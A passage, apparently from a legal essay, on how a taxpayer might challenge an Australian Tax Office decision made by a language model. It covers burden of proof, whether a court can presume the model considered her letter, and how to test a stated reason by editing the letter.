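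**The burden of proof.** A person who asks an Australian court to set aside a decision generally has to prove that something was wrong with it. Reid would have no realistic hope of proving from scratch that a network had not reasoned, because the ATO has the network. But in Blatch v Archer (1774), Lord Mansfield said that courts should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce. Once Reid shows that no officer considered her letter, a court could reasonably expect the ATO to produce evidence of some other mental process, and draw its own conclusions if the ATO has deleted the records.

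The ATO might ask the court to presume that the model had considered everything in the letter. Canadian courts ordinarily presume this of officials, and the court in Battista found nothing in the use of Chinook to displace the presumption. The presumption about officials rests on long experience of people who know their duties and can usually follow them. Nobody has comparable experience of a language model's one-word answers, so a court should want evidence that the presumption fits the model.

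### Disproving a stated reason

Reid's side has an easier task if the ATO commits to a reason. If the reason is that three weeks in hospital cannot explain a five-month delay, she can test it without a theory of reasoning or access to the model's activations, by lengthening the stay in her letter and checking whether the model still refuses.

The test can miss a real reason when a model has two grounds for refusing and either is enough. Suppose it refuses anyone whose illness is too short and also anyone who attaches no documents. Lengthening Reid's hospital stay would not change the output, even though the stated reason was real. Her expert should therefore attach a medical certificate to both versions of the letter before changing the stay. If the model then refuses for a three-week stay and cancels the interest for a five-month stay, the stated reason passes the test.

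Disproving the stated reason would not prove that the model failed to reason, since it might have reasoned on some other ground. But a court can often act without knowing what really happened. In the census case, the Supreme Court sent the decision back after finding the official reason contrived. In Avon Downs v Federal Commissioner of Taxation (1949), another dispute about whether the Commissioner was "satisfied" of something, Justice Dixon of Australia's High Court said that a court need not identify exactly where the Commissioner went wrong if it can see that he must have gone wrong somehow.

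The ATO has no such shortcut if it wants to prove that the model reasoned. It would have to establish all five claims about the output, from a feature's influence to a mental process on the right question. If a court were 85 per cent confident of each claim, given the ones before it, it would be only 44 per cent confident of all five.
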